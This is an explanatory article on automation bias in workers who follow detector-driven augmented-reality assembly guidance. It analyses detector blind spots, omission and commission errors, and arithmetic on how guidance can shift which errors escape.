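# Automation bias in workers who follow augmented-reality guidance driven by detectors

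## What is detector-driven AR guidance, and what is automation bias?

Augmented-reality (AR) guidance uses a headset, projector or screen to add instructions to a worker's view of the real workpiece. The added graphics or text are called the overlay. In detector-driven guidance, the overlay's content depends on a detector, which is software that recognises objects, actions or assembly states from camera images. Such a system can warn a worker who picks up the wrong part and hold back the next instruction until the current step looks complete.

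Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists began to study it in the 1990s, mostly with pilots and with students in simulated cockpits. It matters in guided assembly because no detector recognises every kind of mistake, and a worker who depends on one may stop looking for the mistakes it cannot recognise.

Fitting a metal bracket to a housing with four screws illustrates both ideas. A camera above the worker's bench shows whether each hole has a screw in it, but not whether the screws are tight. A screw that the worker has only spun down by hand looks the same from above as one at full torque.

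### From the camera to the overlay

The system starts with a camera image of the workbench. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance*, Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues (2026) mounted a single colour camera over a laboratory workstation where eight people assembled and dismantled a pneumatic piston. In *Error Management for Augmented Reality Assembly Instructions*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues streamed video from the worker's headset, a Microsoft HoloLens 2, to a server on the local network.

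The detector turns each picture into labels. In the piston study, a neural network drew boxes around nine kinds of component and two screwdrivers, while separate software tracked the hands. To recognize actions, the system combined cues. For example, it registered a pick when the image changed inside a parts bin's region and the hand was there for enough frames. At the bracket station, the result might be one box labeled "bracket", four labeled "screw", and a record that a hand went to the screw bin.

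Software then compares these labels with a plan. Delphin and colleagues write the plan as a list of stages, each with its part or tool, its place on the bench and its conditions for completion. If parts can go on in any order, as the bracket's screws could, the software accepts any order. Stanescu and colleagues use a graph, in which each node is a state of the half-built object and each link is the addition or removal of a part. They also add nodes for common mistakes, such as putting a part in a neighbouring hole, fitting it the wrong way round, or using a look-alike. The software can then identify the specific mistake and offer a repair, whereas a simpler system could only report that something is wrong. But somebody has to define the mistakes beforehand, and their list doesn't include a part that is in the right place but badly fastened.

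The overlay comes last. In the fullest version of the piston system, a light-blue box marked the bin to pick from, a cyan outline showed where the part should go, and a status banner turned green for success or red for an error. Stanescu and colleagues highlight the wrong part in red, show the correction in green and animate the repair. The bracket worker would see four highlighted holes. If only three had screws, a red ring would appear around the empty one. Once the fourth screw was in, a green mark and the next instruction would replace the ring. When the worker follows that instruction, the picture changes and the loop repeats.

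Manufacturers can buy systems of this kind, such as Step Check from the software company PTC. PTC's *Vuforia Step Check Brings AI-Enhanced Visual Inspection to Manufacturing* describes instructions that appear on the part itself while software checks for missing or misaligned parts and displays a coloured pass or fail. Some systems use other sensors as well as cameras. The trade-press article *Projected Reality Delivers Real Benefits* describes Light Guide, a projection system that can use machine vision to confirm that the operator is reaching for the right bin, a weigh scale to confirm the part, and a torque wrench to confirm that a bolt is tight. Connecting such a wrench to the bracket station in the example, which has only a camera, would close the gap there.

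### Fixed instructions and guidance that reacts

Much AR guidance has no such loop. Fixed AR instructions show the planned steps in order and move on when the worker presses a button or gives a command. The device may track its own position to place the graphics, but it does not sense the work. *Augmented Assembly* (Kyaw, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these fixed sequences with its own headset system, which changes its instructions according to which part the user picks up and where the user puts it. Delphin and colleagues also note that earlier AR guidance gave instructions at the workplace without checking what the operator had done.

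The two kinds of guidance differ in what workers checking their own work can infer from a new instruction. Under fixed guidance, step 8 appears because the worker asked for it, and it would appear even if the bracket had four loose screws or no screws at all. The worker therefore has every reason to know that it carries no information about step 7. Under detector-driven guidance, step 8 appears because some condition on step 7 was met, so it carries information about that condition only.

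A single system can also separate the instructions from the pass or fail signal. Delphin and colleagues compared full, reduced and "no" guidance, but the no-guidance display still named the current stage and kept a status tab that turned green or red. All participants therefore had the detector's result displayed in every trial. The comparison helps show how much instruction people need, but it cannot show how the same people would have checked their work with no detector running.

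### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

The standard account of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their co-workers. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes their formal definition, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Here, the person consults the aid instead of the work, which usually does no harm because the aid is usually right.

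A wrong aid can lead to two kinds of error. Skitka defines them in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, includes both kinds of error in its account of automation bias, and adds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

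At the bracket station, a worker makes an omission error when a screw is loose and they move on without testing it because no warning appeared. A worker makes a commission error by following a wrong output. Suppose glare hides a screw head from the detector, and the overlay marks that hole as empty. The worker sees a screw there but trusts the overlay anyway, and takes out a good screw to replace it.

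Manufacturing engineers use "omission error" differently. Stanescu and colleagues use it for a part the worker forgot to install, which is clearer to call a skipped step. A skipped step may lead to an omission error in Skitka's sense if the detector misses it and the worker then fails to notice. A loose screw may do the same, even though the worker has skipped nothing.

Skitka's definition is also hard to apply to a single error, because it contains the word "because" and nobody can observe the cause. Workers overlooked loose screws long before AR. If a loose screw leaves the station under a green mark, the worker may have relied on the mark or may have been tired. Only a comparison between people who do the same work with and without the aid can show whether the aid causes such errors.

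### Complacency

Complacency, in this literature, means monitoring an automated aid too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Both novices and experts show it, and simple practice does not remove it. Assembly seems to fit this description fairly well, since the worker's hands and eyes are already busy with the parts.

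Complacency concerns where a person's attention goes while the aid is running, whereas automation bias concerns how the person uses the aid's output when deciding whether to act. A bracket worker who never checks whether the overlay is keeping up with the work is complacent. A worker who looks at the green mark, considers it, and leaves a loose screw untightened shows automation bias. The loose screw goes out either way, and the finished unit would look the same. Commission errors make the difference clearer, because a worker who sees the screw and still removes it has not failed to look.

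Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention as the common element. Skitka's data give this some support. Among participants who had an aid, those who felt it let them off-load responsibility for the monitoring tasks made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because it comes from 39 people whose attitudes were measured after the task.

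Skitka concludes that a general tendency toward complacency does not cause automation bias, because people with an aid missed events that people without one caught. This is a persuasive argument that the participants were not merely inattentive, but it does not rule out complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense, which is a response to having an aid. If people checked the gauges less often because they had an automated monitor, the result would be the same.

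### How "no problem found" becomes "this step is correct"

The bracket worker gets a green mark, a new instruction and no warnings. It is easy to take any of these as approval of the whole step, even though the worker never receives a message that the screws are tight.

The absence of a warning is the most ambiguous signal. The worker sees the same display, with no red ring, whether the detector checked the holes and correctly found no fault, missed a fault, or was not built to recognise that kind of fault. In tests by Kyaw and colleagues, a red cross appeared for 91.8% of wrong selections, so about one in twelve went unmarked. At the bracket station, the overlay would never flag a loose screw, and nothing on the display would reveal this limitation.

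A completion mark looks more definite, but its meaning depends on a rule the worker may never have seen. In Kyaw and colleagues' system, a green tick appears when the user's hand enters the box around the right component, so it confirms the choice of part but doesn't check how the user then fits it. On Light Guide, a green mark after a bolt-tightening step can be based on a torque wrench reading. Even within one system, the evidence behind a mark can vary from part to part. Delphin and colleagues' software showed participants the same green banner whichever part they had just fitted, but it judged some parts' orientation much more accurately than others. It was correct in about 96% of validation images for the piston's front and rear covers, and in 28.5% for the piston rod, which has three possible orientations in their scheme. The stage checks could still use the piston rod judgement.

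The green mark on the bracket correctly shows that there are four screws in four holes, but it doesn't show whether they are tight. A worker who leaves a loose screw because of the mark makes an omission error, since the output is correct but the worker takes it to cover more than it does. If the mark had appeared with one hole empty, the output would have been false, and moving on because of it would have been a commission error. Better screw recognition would reduce false marks, but it wouldn't prevent the omission error and might even make the mark more convincing.

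"Next step" is the least conspicuous of the signals because it looks like an instruction, but in many systems it is also a judgement on the step just done. On PTC's inspection product, according to PTC's *Augmented Reality for Quality Inspection*, the technician triggers the next step while the software shows pass or fail for the current state. In the piston system, the software can infer from the worker's next pick that a stage has ended. Applied to the bracket, that rule is slightly circular. When the worker reaches for the next part, the software treats the reach as the end of the bracket step, checks what it can, and shows the new instruction, which the worker may read as confirmation that the bracket was finished. The piston system also let the operator advance it by hand after it had missed an event, in which case the new instruction rested on the operator's decision alone.

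The design of the signals allows assembly workers to read them in this way, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

### Two questions about errors

Detector-driven guidance can reduce total errors even as workers catch fewer unflagged errors, meaning real errors about which the detector gives no warning. For the bracket, the first measure is the share of units that leave the station with a missing, wrong or loose screw, and the second is the share of loose screws that workers find and tighten unprompted. If the overlay eliminates missing screws but workers stop testing each screw before passing the unit on, fewer brackets may leave with an error overall while more leave with a loose screw.

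Skitka's first experiment shows this divergence. Eighty students did a simulated flight task in which 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, required a response. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. These students knew that the monitor was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for the students without the monitor. Of the six events that the monitor failed to announce, they missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for the unaided group. Overall, the students with the monitor gained about eleven correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it was silent or wrong, for a net gain of about five.

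The participants were students using a computer and joystick, with no workpiece, so the figures should not be applied to a factory. The researchers could separate the two answers because they knew about every event, including those the monitor missed. Factories seldom have such a complete record. Delphin and colleagues counted failed stages in piston assembly and found 11 under full guidance, 9 under reduced guidance and 9 under no guidance, with no detectable difference between conditions. The counts came from the system's own stage decisions, so they would not include mistakes the system had missed.

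## Which work errors do detectors fail to flag?

At the bracket station, errors could go unflagged in four ways. The detector may not have been trained to recognise a bracket from the wrong batch. It may have been trained to recognise an empty hole but still miss one in poor light. It cannot detect torque. The software may also record the screw step as complete because the worker reached for the next part, and then never recheck it.

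Engineers usually report recall, the share of errors flagged among the kinds the detector was built to recognise. The flag rate is the share flagged among all work errors. If half of a station's errors are missing screws and half are loose screws, a detector built only to find missing screws, with 95% recall, flags fewer than half of all errors.

### Errors that nobody built in

Stanescu and colleagues distinguish error states, which they have modelled, from invalid states, which nobody has modelled. To model an error, their software takes the object's digital design, fits a part wrongly and renders training images of the result. This takes much less work than photographing real mistakes, but they modelled only a few kinds of error. Their set includes half-turns but not quarter-turns, allows only one missing part at a time, and leaves out cracks and corrosion.

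It also has no combinations of errors. Stanescu and colleagues justify this by saying that the application will catch the first error immediately, so a second will not build on it. That is true only if the detector catches the first error. After a miss, the object has a fault that the plan for the later steps doesn't include. The review *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) gives the example of a missing screw that causes someone to misplace another component, and finds that most datasets do not label such knock-on errors.

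In *Evaluating the Impact of an Assembly System 4.0 on Human Error*, Humphries, Van de Ven and Ryan (2024) tested a multi-camera workstation by introducing faults on purpose. A researcher assembled pens 100 times, half of them with a fault, and the system flagged 46 of the 50 faults. All four misses involved a spring or an ink chamber. The software identified the part but not its length, so it did not flag one that stuck out by a few millimetres. More training on the same labels would not necessarily fix this, because they did not include length. The 92% detection rate also depends on the researcher's mix of faults, and would be lower in a factory that often received parts of the wrong length.

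### Inside the piston system

The system that Delphin and colleagues built at Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano, runs several checks on each stage, starting with object detection. On 241 validation images, the network found 87.0% of the parts and tools, and 96.7% of its detections were correct. Neither figure measures how often the system catches work errors. If the network misses a part that is present, the likely result is a delay or a false alarm. A work error is more likely to go unflagged when the network mistakes a wrong part for the right one. The piston's front and rear covers could be confused this way because they are similar in size, colour and shape. Off-the-shelf models struggled to tell them apart, particularly when a hand covered part of the view, which is one reason the team trained its own.

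Hand tracking shows where the hand was, but not what the fingers did to a screw. The software reduces the hand to a single point, halfway between the wrist and the knuckle of the index finger, and uses that point to decide whether the hand is in a bin or work area. It can bridge tracking gaps of up to ten frames, or about half a second.

Separate classifiers then label the orientation of each cover as correct, sideways or flipped, and that of the piston rod as correct, sideways or reversed. They don't check the orientation of screws, nuts and tie-rods, because the shape of these parts allows only one valid orientation. However, these parts hold the piston together, and a nut can be correctly oriented but badly seated on its thread.

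The software also compares the path of the worker's hand with a recording of an expert doing the same action. It uses dynamic time warping, a method that pairs the points of two paths in order while letting either path pause as the other moves on. The cost of pairing the first *i* points of one path with the first *j* points of the other is

D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)],

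where d(i, j) is the straight-line distance between the two points. If the total for the whole path is too large, the stage fails. Since the method allows pauses, a slow worker can still match the expert. The comparison can reveal a hand that went to the wrong place or left out a movement. It doesn't measure force, so a worker could follow the expert's path quite closely and leave a screw under-tightened.

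A stage passes only when the location, orientation, path and tool all meet their conditions. When it fails, the software reports a reason, such as a missing or incorrect object, tool, orientation, hand path or sequence. None of these reasons covers tightness, damage or dirt, so a cross-threaded nut could pass every check if the right tool was present and the hand moved as expected.

Delphin and colleagues' logs cannot show how often the system passed faulty work. The team found 11 missed events in 677 stage records by reviewing a log of manual interventions. If the system fails to detect that a stage has ended, the worker is stuck until somebody steps in, but if it passes a bad stage, the work continues and no intervention is logged. The team did not measure false triggers and had no independently labelled record of events to check against.

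### What the camera cannot see

The important quantity for a bolt is preload, the clamping force that tightening produces. *PreForceVision* (2026) explains that even torque is an indirect measure of preload, because friction in the thread and under the head takes up much of the applied torque, and the amount varies with lubrication, coatings and surface roughness. Most camera methods for inspecting bolts instead estimate something visible, such as how far the bolt has turned. *PreForceVision* itself tries to estimate preload optically from the deformation of the bolt head, but ordinary workstation cameras are not set up for that measurement.

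Some looseness is easy to see. One of the errors Humphries and colleagues seeded was a pen tip not screwed on tightly enough, and none of the system's four misses involved this error. A loose pen tip presumably leaves a visible gap, which the bracket's hand-tightened screws do not.

Even the presence of a screw can be hard to confirm. In *Learning-based Stage Verification System in Manual Assembly Scenarios* (2025), the fixed-focus depth camera could not resolve screws clearly, so the researchers used a smartphone camera at close range. Their network sorted screw holes into empty, in progress and fully assembled. The "fully assembled" label was based on appearance, without a torque reading. *Automated machine vision control system for technological nodes assembly process* (2023) instead estimated torque from the current in a cordless screwdriver's motor, to within 0.5 newton-metres of the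 actual value.

A connector behind a panel poses a similar problem, because an unlatched plug may look the same as a latched one. Sound might help. *IndEgo* (2025), a dataset of industrial work recorded with camera glasses, gives the example of a battery that clicks when attached to a drill. But in its mistake-detection tests, adding sound to the video raised the best model's F1 score only from 0.38 to 0.41 and slightly lowered two other models' scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

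Hands and tools can also briefly block the view. Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, recorded 13 people assembling and dismantling a real angle grinder, using four fixed cameras and one on the person's glasses. Their labels mark when each camera's view of the action was blocked, so researchers can separate errors that were out of view from visible errors that the software misjudged.

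A blocked view can cause either a false alarm or a missed error, depending on what is hidden. In Humphries and colleagues' test, hands once hid a part as it went into the pen. The system hadn't detected any part arriving, so it wouldn't continue until the researcher took the part out and inserted it again in view. In a later trial with participants, something hid the distinguishing features of a wrong part. Enough of the part was visible for the system to detect it but not to identify it, and the system labelled it as correct.

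### Steps wrongly recorded as complete

A detector can recognise which step a person is doing without checking whether they do it well. PREGO, a system from 2024, compares the step it recognises with the expected step. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) point out in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* that a badly executed action can pass such a check because it still looks like the expected step. Their own system assesses execution separately, but when identifying skipped steps it counts any attempt as done, even a faulty one. It also finalises its list of skipped steps only when the video ends, because a missing step may still come later. On an assembly line, other parts might by then cover the place where the step was missed.

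*RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AR assistant of the same name that is meant to keep a more careful record of completed steps. A language model turns written instructions into a graph of which steps must come before others. Every five seconds, a second model takes recent frames from the headset camera, sampled at one per second, and identifies the current action and its status. If the action requires an earlier step that the record does not show as complete, RegulAR infers that the user skipped it. The second model flags three other kinds of error directly. A modification is a step done in a different way, such as stirring with a spoon instead of a fork. An addition is an extra action, and a slip is an action that fails to achieve its purpose, such as pouring into the wrong container.

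This design relies heavily on the completion record, since a step wrongly marked complete no longer counts as skipped. Twelve people used RegulAR to make scrambled eggs or scented candles. It recognised 90% of the 93 true completions in the logs but also reported 18 false ones, so roughly one in six of its "complete" labels was wrong. Some of the false reports may only have been early, but RegulAR does not reopen a completed action unless a later error invalidates it.

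The same logs give its performance on errors:

| Kind of error | Actual errors | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | 21 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Slip | 7 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Modification | 59 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Addition | 22 | 0.91 | 10 |

RegulAR caught five of seven slips (95% confidence interval about 29% to 96%) and 16 of 21 skipped steps (about 53% to 92%). The intervals are wide because the counts are small.

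The figures are probably also too favourable, because Ye and colleagues did not score error recognition in the roughly 10% of observations where RegulAR misrecognised the action itself. If skipped steps were as common in those observations as elsewhere, and RegulAR flagged none of them, its recall for skipped steps would fall from 0.76 to about 0.69. It could fall further if people's actions are harder to recognise when they are making a mistake. The five-second cycle may also miss brief actions, and the camera can't directly observe hidden conditions such as temperature.

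### The alarm threshold

Most detectors score how likely an error is, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the overlay shows a warning. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real errors. The miss rate and the false alarm rate should be read together, because a detector that raised an alarm at every step would miss no errors.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVIA*, show how sharply a detector's recall can fall when false alarms are limited. They set the threshold of their detector, PROVIA, to allow 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute of correct work. Over an eight-hour shift of correct work, these limits would mean about 48, 240 and 480 false alarms. They also tested simple rules that use no video and raise alarms based on elapsed time or a step's position in the sequence. The table gives PROVIA's recall, with the best result from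 these rules in brackets.

| Recordings | 0.1 per minute | 0.5 per minute | 1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D (cooking) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.60 (0.53) | 0.84 (0.83) |
| HoloAssist (mixed tasks) | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.21 (0.14) |
| IndustReal (toy assembly) | 0.10 (0.29) | 0.39 (0.59) | 0.67 (0.88) |

The cooking result at one false alarm per minute is less impressive when compared with the blind rule. Nearly a third of the steps in those recordings contain mistakes, so frequent alarms will catch many mistakes by chance. On the assembly recordings, no method that Wen and colleagues tested beat all the blind rules at any limit. That test had only 17 mistakes, and the researchers set the thresholds using four other mistakes, so it is weak evidence about which method is best. It does show that a recall of 0.67 is not evidence that a detector understands the work.

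Changing a detector's threshold only trades false alarms for misses, but giving it better information can reduce both. Ye and colleagues compared RegulAR with the same model using the written instructions without the graph. Without the graph, the model caught 67% of 18 skipped steps and raised 45 false alarms about skipped steps, many of them over harmless changes in order. With the graph, it caught slightly more of the skipped steps and raised five false alarms.

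### Results on industrial video

*IndEgo* reports a larger test of industrial mistakes, using 1,166 recordings of 25 tasks, including assembly, repair and logistics. Participants made some of the mistakes deliberately. Without special training, the best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had a recall of 48.2% and a precision of 35.6%, so it missed about half of the mistakes and nearly two in three of its alarms were false. A smaller model with a trained classifier reached 56.7% recall at 30.4% precision. *IndEgo* does not report false alarms per minute, so these results cannot be compared directly with PROVIA's.

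The models in that test date from early 2025, and detectors have improved since. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) found that general models that process images and text can detect cooking mistakes surprisingly well from the task instructions alone. Feldman and colleagues trained a model on cooking videos that included mistakes. Its F1 score was 84.1% for telling mistakes from correct actions, but 56.4% for slips. Slips matter most in the finished product because, by definition, the step has not achieved its goal.

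Cooking results may not carry over to a workbench, where steps can be shorter and hands and tools cover more of the object. Wen and colleagues also ran PROVIA on the angle-grinder recordings, where steps last one or two seconds. Given one mistaken step and one correct step, it scored the mistaken one higher about 57% of the time. Chance is 50%, and the other methods did worse than PROVIA.

A detector that scores very well on a benchmark could still flag few of the errors in a factory. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* found no well-defined system for classifying errors across datasets, and sparse labels for the errors they contain. Annotators who find mistakes by watching video can label only what the video shows. If a loose screw looked tight, they would not label it as an error, and the benchmark would not count it as a miss when the detector failed to flag it.

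### Do detectors and people miss the same errors?

Which errors a detector misses affects how many get past both the detector and the worker. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 errors and a worker checking alone would miss 40. If the misses are unrelated, about eight errors get past both. If the worker would also miss every error the detector misses, all 20 do. Both figures assume that the worker checks as carefully with the detector as without it.

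Workers and detectors probably both have trouble with parts that look alike. Stanescu and colleagues based their error categories on observations of people at a workbench, who chose similar parts and confused symmetrical positions. Their detector has to tell the same similar images apart, and they suspect that small screws, whose presence or position barely changes the image, confused one version of it. So a worker who picks up the wrong cover because it looks like the right one is relying on a detector that may have the same difficulty.

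A headset camera has roughly the same view as the worker, so a hand or tool that hides an error from the worker may also hide it from the detector. An outside camera can see around the hand or tool. In *IndEgo*'s tests on ten tasks, the outside view helped most when something blocked the worker's view or the mistake was out of focus, but adding it raised the best model's average F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.44. *A Multi-Camera Vision-Based Approach for Fine-Grained Assembly Quality Control* (2025) used three cameras to inspect screws and bolts on industrial frames, including one to cover details that might be hidden from the other two.

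Workers can catch other errors that detectors miss. *IndEgo* also includes questions about short clips of single actions. People answered 90.0% of them correctly, and the best model answered 64.1%. One model apparently confused attaching a part with detaching it, a mistake few workers would make about their own actions. Workers can also feel some faults that aren't visible, such as a screw that still turns under the screwdriver or a plug that hasn't latched.

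Direct evidence is scarce. In Humphries and colleagues' trial, people with ordinary on-screen instructions noticed only 20 of the 32 errors they made. The detector was tested on 50 seeded errors in a separate experiment, so its misses cannot be matched with theirs error by error. A proper comparison would give the same faulty units to the detector and to workers without it, and record which faults each missed.

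## How can a falling error rate hide unflagged errors?

A detector removes some errors that workers would have missed, but it may also change how carefully they look for the rest. Simple arithmetic can separate the two effects.

### Counting escaped errors

Suppose that workers without guidance make N₀ errors in a batch and correct a share h₀ of them, which is their own catch rate. The remaining errors escape, meaning that they are still present when the unit leaves the workstation:

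escaped errors without guidance = N₀(1 − h₀)

With guidance, workers make N₁ errors and the detector flags a share q of them. Workers fix a share f of the flagged errors, so N₁q(1 − f) of these escape. The other N₁(1 − q) errors produce no warning. Workers find a share h₁ of them unprompted, and the rest escape. Adding the two groups gives:

escaped errors with guidance = N₁[q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − h₁)]

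Because q is the flag rate and not recall, errors of a type the detector wasn't built to detect count as unflagged. If a false alarm leads a worker to remove a good screw, that error counts in N₁.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same split for software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They separated the reader's chance of missing a cancer when the software succeeds (corresponding to 1 − f) from the chance when it fails (corresponding to 1 − h₁). They did not assume that a reader with a wrong output does as well as a reader with no output.

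*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies a person's miss rate of 20% by an AI system's 40% to get a joint failure rate of 8%. This assumes that their misses are independent and that the person checks as carefully with the AI system as without it. If the person found only 50% of the hazards that the AI system missed, the joint failure rate would be 20%, the same as for the person alone.

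The example below uses invented numbers. Workers make 100 errors with or without guidance (N₀ = N₁ = 100) and catch 60% of them unaided (h₀ = 0.6). The detector flags 75% of errors (q = 0.75), and workers fix 95% of those (f = 0.95). The unaided catch rate is close to the rate in Humphries and colleagues' trial, where people noticed 20 of their 32 errors. Inspectors may do better. *DVQI* (2023) cites a Sandia National Laboratories study in which inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects.

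| Situation | Flaggable errors that escape | Unflagged errors that escape | Total | Unflagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Guidance, checking unchanged (h₁ = 0.6) | 3.75 | 10 | 13.75 | 73% |
| Guidance, less checking (h₁ = 0.2) | 3.75 | 20 | 23.75 | 84% |

In the first row, "unflagged" means errors that the detector would not have flagged if it had been running. The fractions are averages over many batches.

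If workers keep checking as before, guidance cuts escaped errors from 40 to 13.75. If their catch rate on unflagged errors falls to 0.2, 23.75 errors escape. That total is still 41% lower than without guidance, but the number of unflagged errors that escape has doubled from 10 to 20.

### A changed mix of errors or changed behaviour

A larger share of unflagged errors among escapes doesn't prove automation bias. The share grows from 25% to 73% even when workers check exactly as they did before, because the detector has removed most of the other errors and the same ten unflagged errors make up more of what is left. If workers fixed every flagged error, all the escapes would be unflagged, however carefully people checked.

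The number of unflagged errors that escape is better evidence of a fall in checking, but it can mislead too. Twenty would also escape if workers still caught 60% of unflagged errors but made 50 of them, perhaps because a new product has more screws to tighten. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how many unflagged errors workers made as well as how many escaped.

Experimenters can rule out a changed mix by having the same people judge the same cases before and after they see an aid's output. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven such clinical studies. Overall accuracy rose in all seven, but accuracy on the cases that the AI got wrong fell in six. Radiologists' overall accuracy on knee scans rose from 76% to 77%, while their accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell from 73% to 66%. In a study of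 colorectal endoscopy, overall accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, while accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong fell from 52% to 42%. The exception was a small study of spinal X-rays, where accuracy on such cases rose from 78% to 86%.

These falls cannot come from a different mix of cases. But they include responses to false alarms as well as to missed findings, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI system. The clinicians also had to answer before seeing the aid's output, which an assembly worker following an overlay does not do. Answering first may have made them less willing to change their minds, so the effect could be larger when people see the output from the start.

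### When guidance increases the total

Guidance does net harm when more errors escape with it than without it. If the number of errors made stays the same, N cancels out and the condition becomes:

qf + (1 − q)h₁ < h₀

The left side is the share of all errors that workers fix under guidance, and the right side is the share they fix without it. In the example with less checking, the left side is 0.7125 + 0.05, or about 0.76, which is above the right side's 0.6. Even if workers stopped looking for unflagged errors, 28.75 errors would escape, fewer than the 40 that escape without guidance.

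A less capable detector would not leave that margin. With h₁ = 0, guidance does net harm when q is below h₀/f = 0.6/0.95 ≈ 0.63. If workers caught 70% to 80% of errors unaided, as the inspectors in the Sandia study did, the threshold would be about 0.74 to 0.84. A detector has to flag more errors when workers are good at checking their own work, because it has to make up for the checking they stop doing.

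Recall can hide this problem. A supplier could truthfully advertise 95% recall for the detector that finds 95% of missing screws, but at a station where half of all errors are loose screws, the detector's flag rate is only 0.475. If workers checked as before, about 23 errors would escape. With h₁ = 0.2, about 44 would escape, which is more than the 40 that escape without guidance.

Campagner and colleagues derive a more general version of the condition. People do better with an aid than alone only if it leads them to change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

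Guidance might also prevent errors, which would make N₁ smaller than N₀. If workers made 80 errors instead of 100 and nothing else in the last row of the table changed, 19 would escape. But clearer instructions may do more to prevent wrong parts than loose screws. If all 20 prevented errors were flaggable, total escapes would fall only to 22.75, and unflagged escapes would stay at 20.

Improving the detector helps if workers' checking doesn't change. Strigini and colleagues measure the importance of the machine's output by how much more often people fail when the machine fails than when it succeeds, which is f − h₁ here. Flagging one more error prevents f − h₁ escapes on average, or 0.35 when h₁ = 0.6 and 0.75 when h₁ = 0.2. A detector upgrade therefore looks most valuable at stations where workers have largely stopped checking.

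Strigini and colleagues also warn that people may become less attentive as the machine gets better. Suppose an upgrade raises the flag rate from 0.75 to 0.85, and workers' catch rate on unflagged errors falls in response from 0.6 to 0.2. Escaped errors then rise from 13.75 to 16.25.

### Errors that are hard for people too

The example assumes workers are equally good at finding both kinds of error. Suppose instead that, unaided, they catch 70% of the errors the detector can flag and 30% of the others. They still miss 40 errors in total, but 17.5 are now ones the detector does not flag. If they check as carefully with guidance as without it, they miss 21.25 errors, compared with 13.75 in the original example. The detector is less useful here because it mostly finds errors workers would have found anyway.

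Workers also catch fewer unflagged errors to begin with, so fewer additional errors escape when they check less. If their own catch rate on unflagged errors falls to 0.2, 2.5 more errors escape. If they stop checking for them completely, 7.5 more escape, compared with 15 more in the original example.

Strigini and colleagues express this overlap as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

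P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

With the revised numbers, and with people checking as they would unaided, the product of the two miss rates is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The actual chance that both the detector and the person miss an error is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so the covariance is 0.075. Multiplying the miss rates would therefore understate the share of errors that both miss by 7.5 percentage points.

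Breast screening provides good evidence of such an overlap. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software prompts. On the 45 easier cancers, 44 of the readers found about 90% without the software, and the software alone correctly marked 82%. On the 15 harder cancers, the same readers found 29% without the software, and the software marked 27%.

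The other six readers, who were best at telling cancers from normal cases, found 40% of the harder cancers unaided, but their rate fell by 14.5 percentage points when they used the software. The 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with the software. The original study had found no significant average effect, which could have concealed both changes. But Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the data. The loss is also not clearly due to missing prompts, because they found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers that the software had marked wrongly.

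People and software sometimes miss different things. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, a chest X-ray study, the software found 93% of distinct lesions and 50% of obscure ones. At least one human reader found 12 of the 13 lesions the software missed. That standard is easy to meet with a dozen readers, but it shows that most of those lesions were visible to people.

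Workers may find some unflagged errors, such as a screw that still turns, more easily than flaggable ones. Suppose unaided workers catch 50% of flaggable errors and 90% of unflagged ones. Again 40 errors escape, but only 2.5 of them are unflagged. If guidance lowers workers' own catch rate on unflagged errors to 20%, 20 of these errors escape, eight times as many. Total escapes are 23.75, the same as in the original example, so the total does not show how much more workers' checking has declined in this case.

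### Errors of unequal cost

A count of escaped errors gives a scratched cover the same weight as a loose brake bolt. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that an aid could reduce the number of errors and still increase the total loss if the additional misses have more serious consequences.

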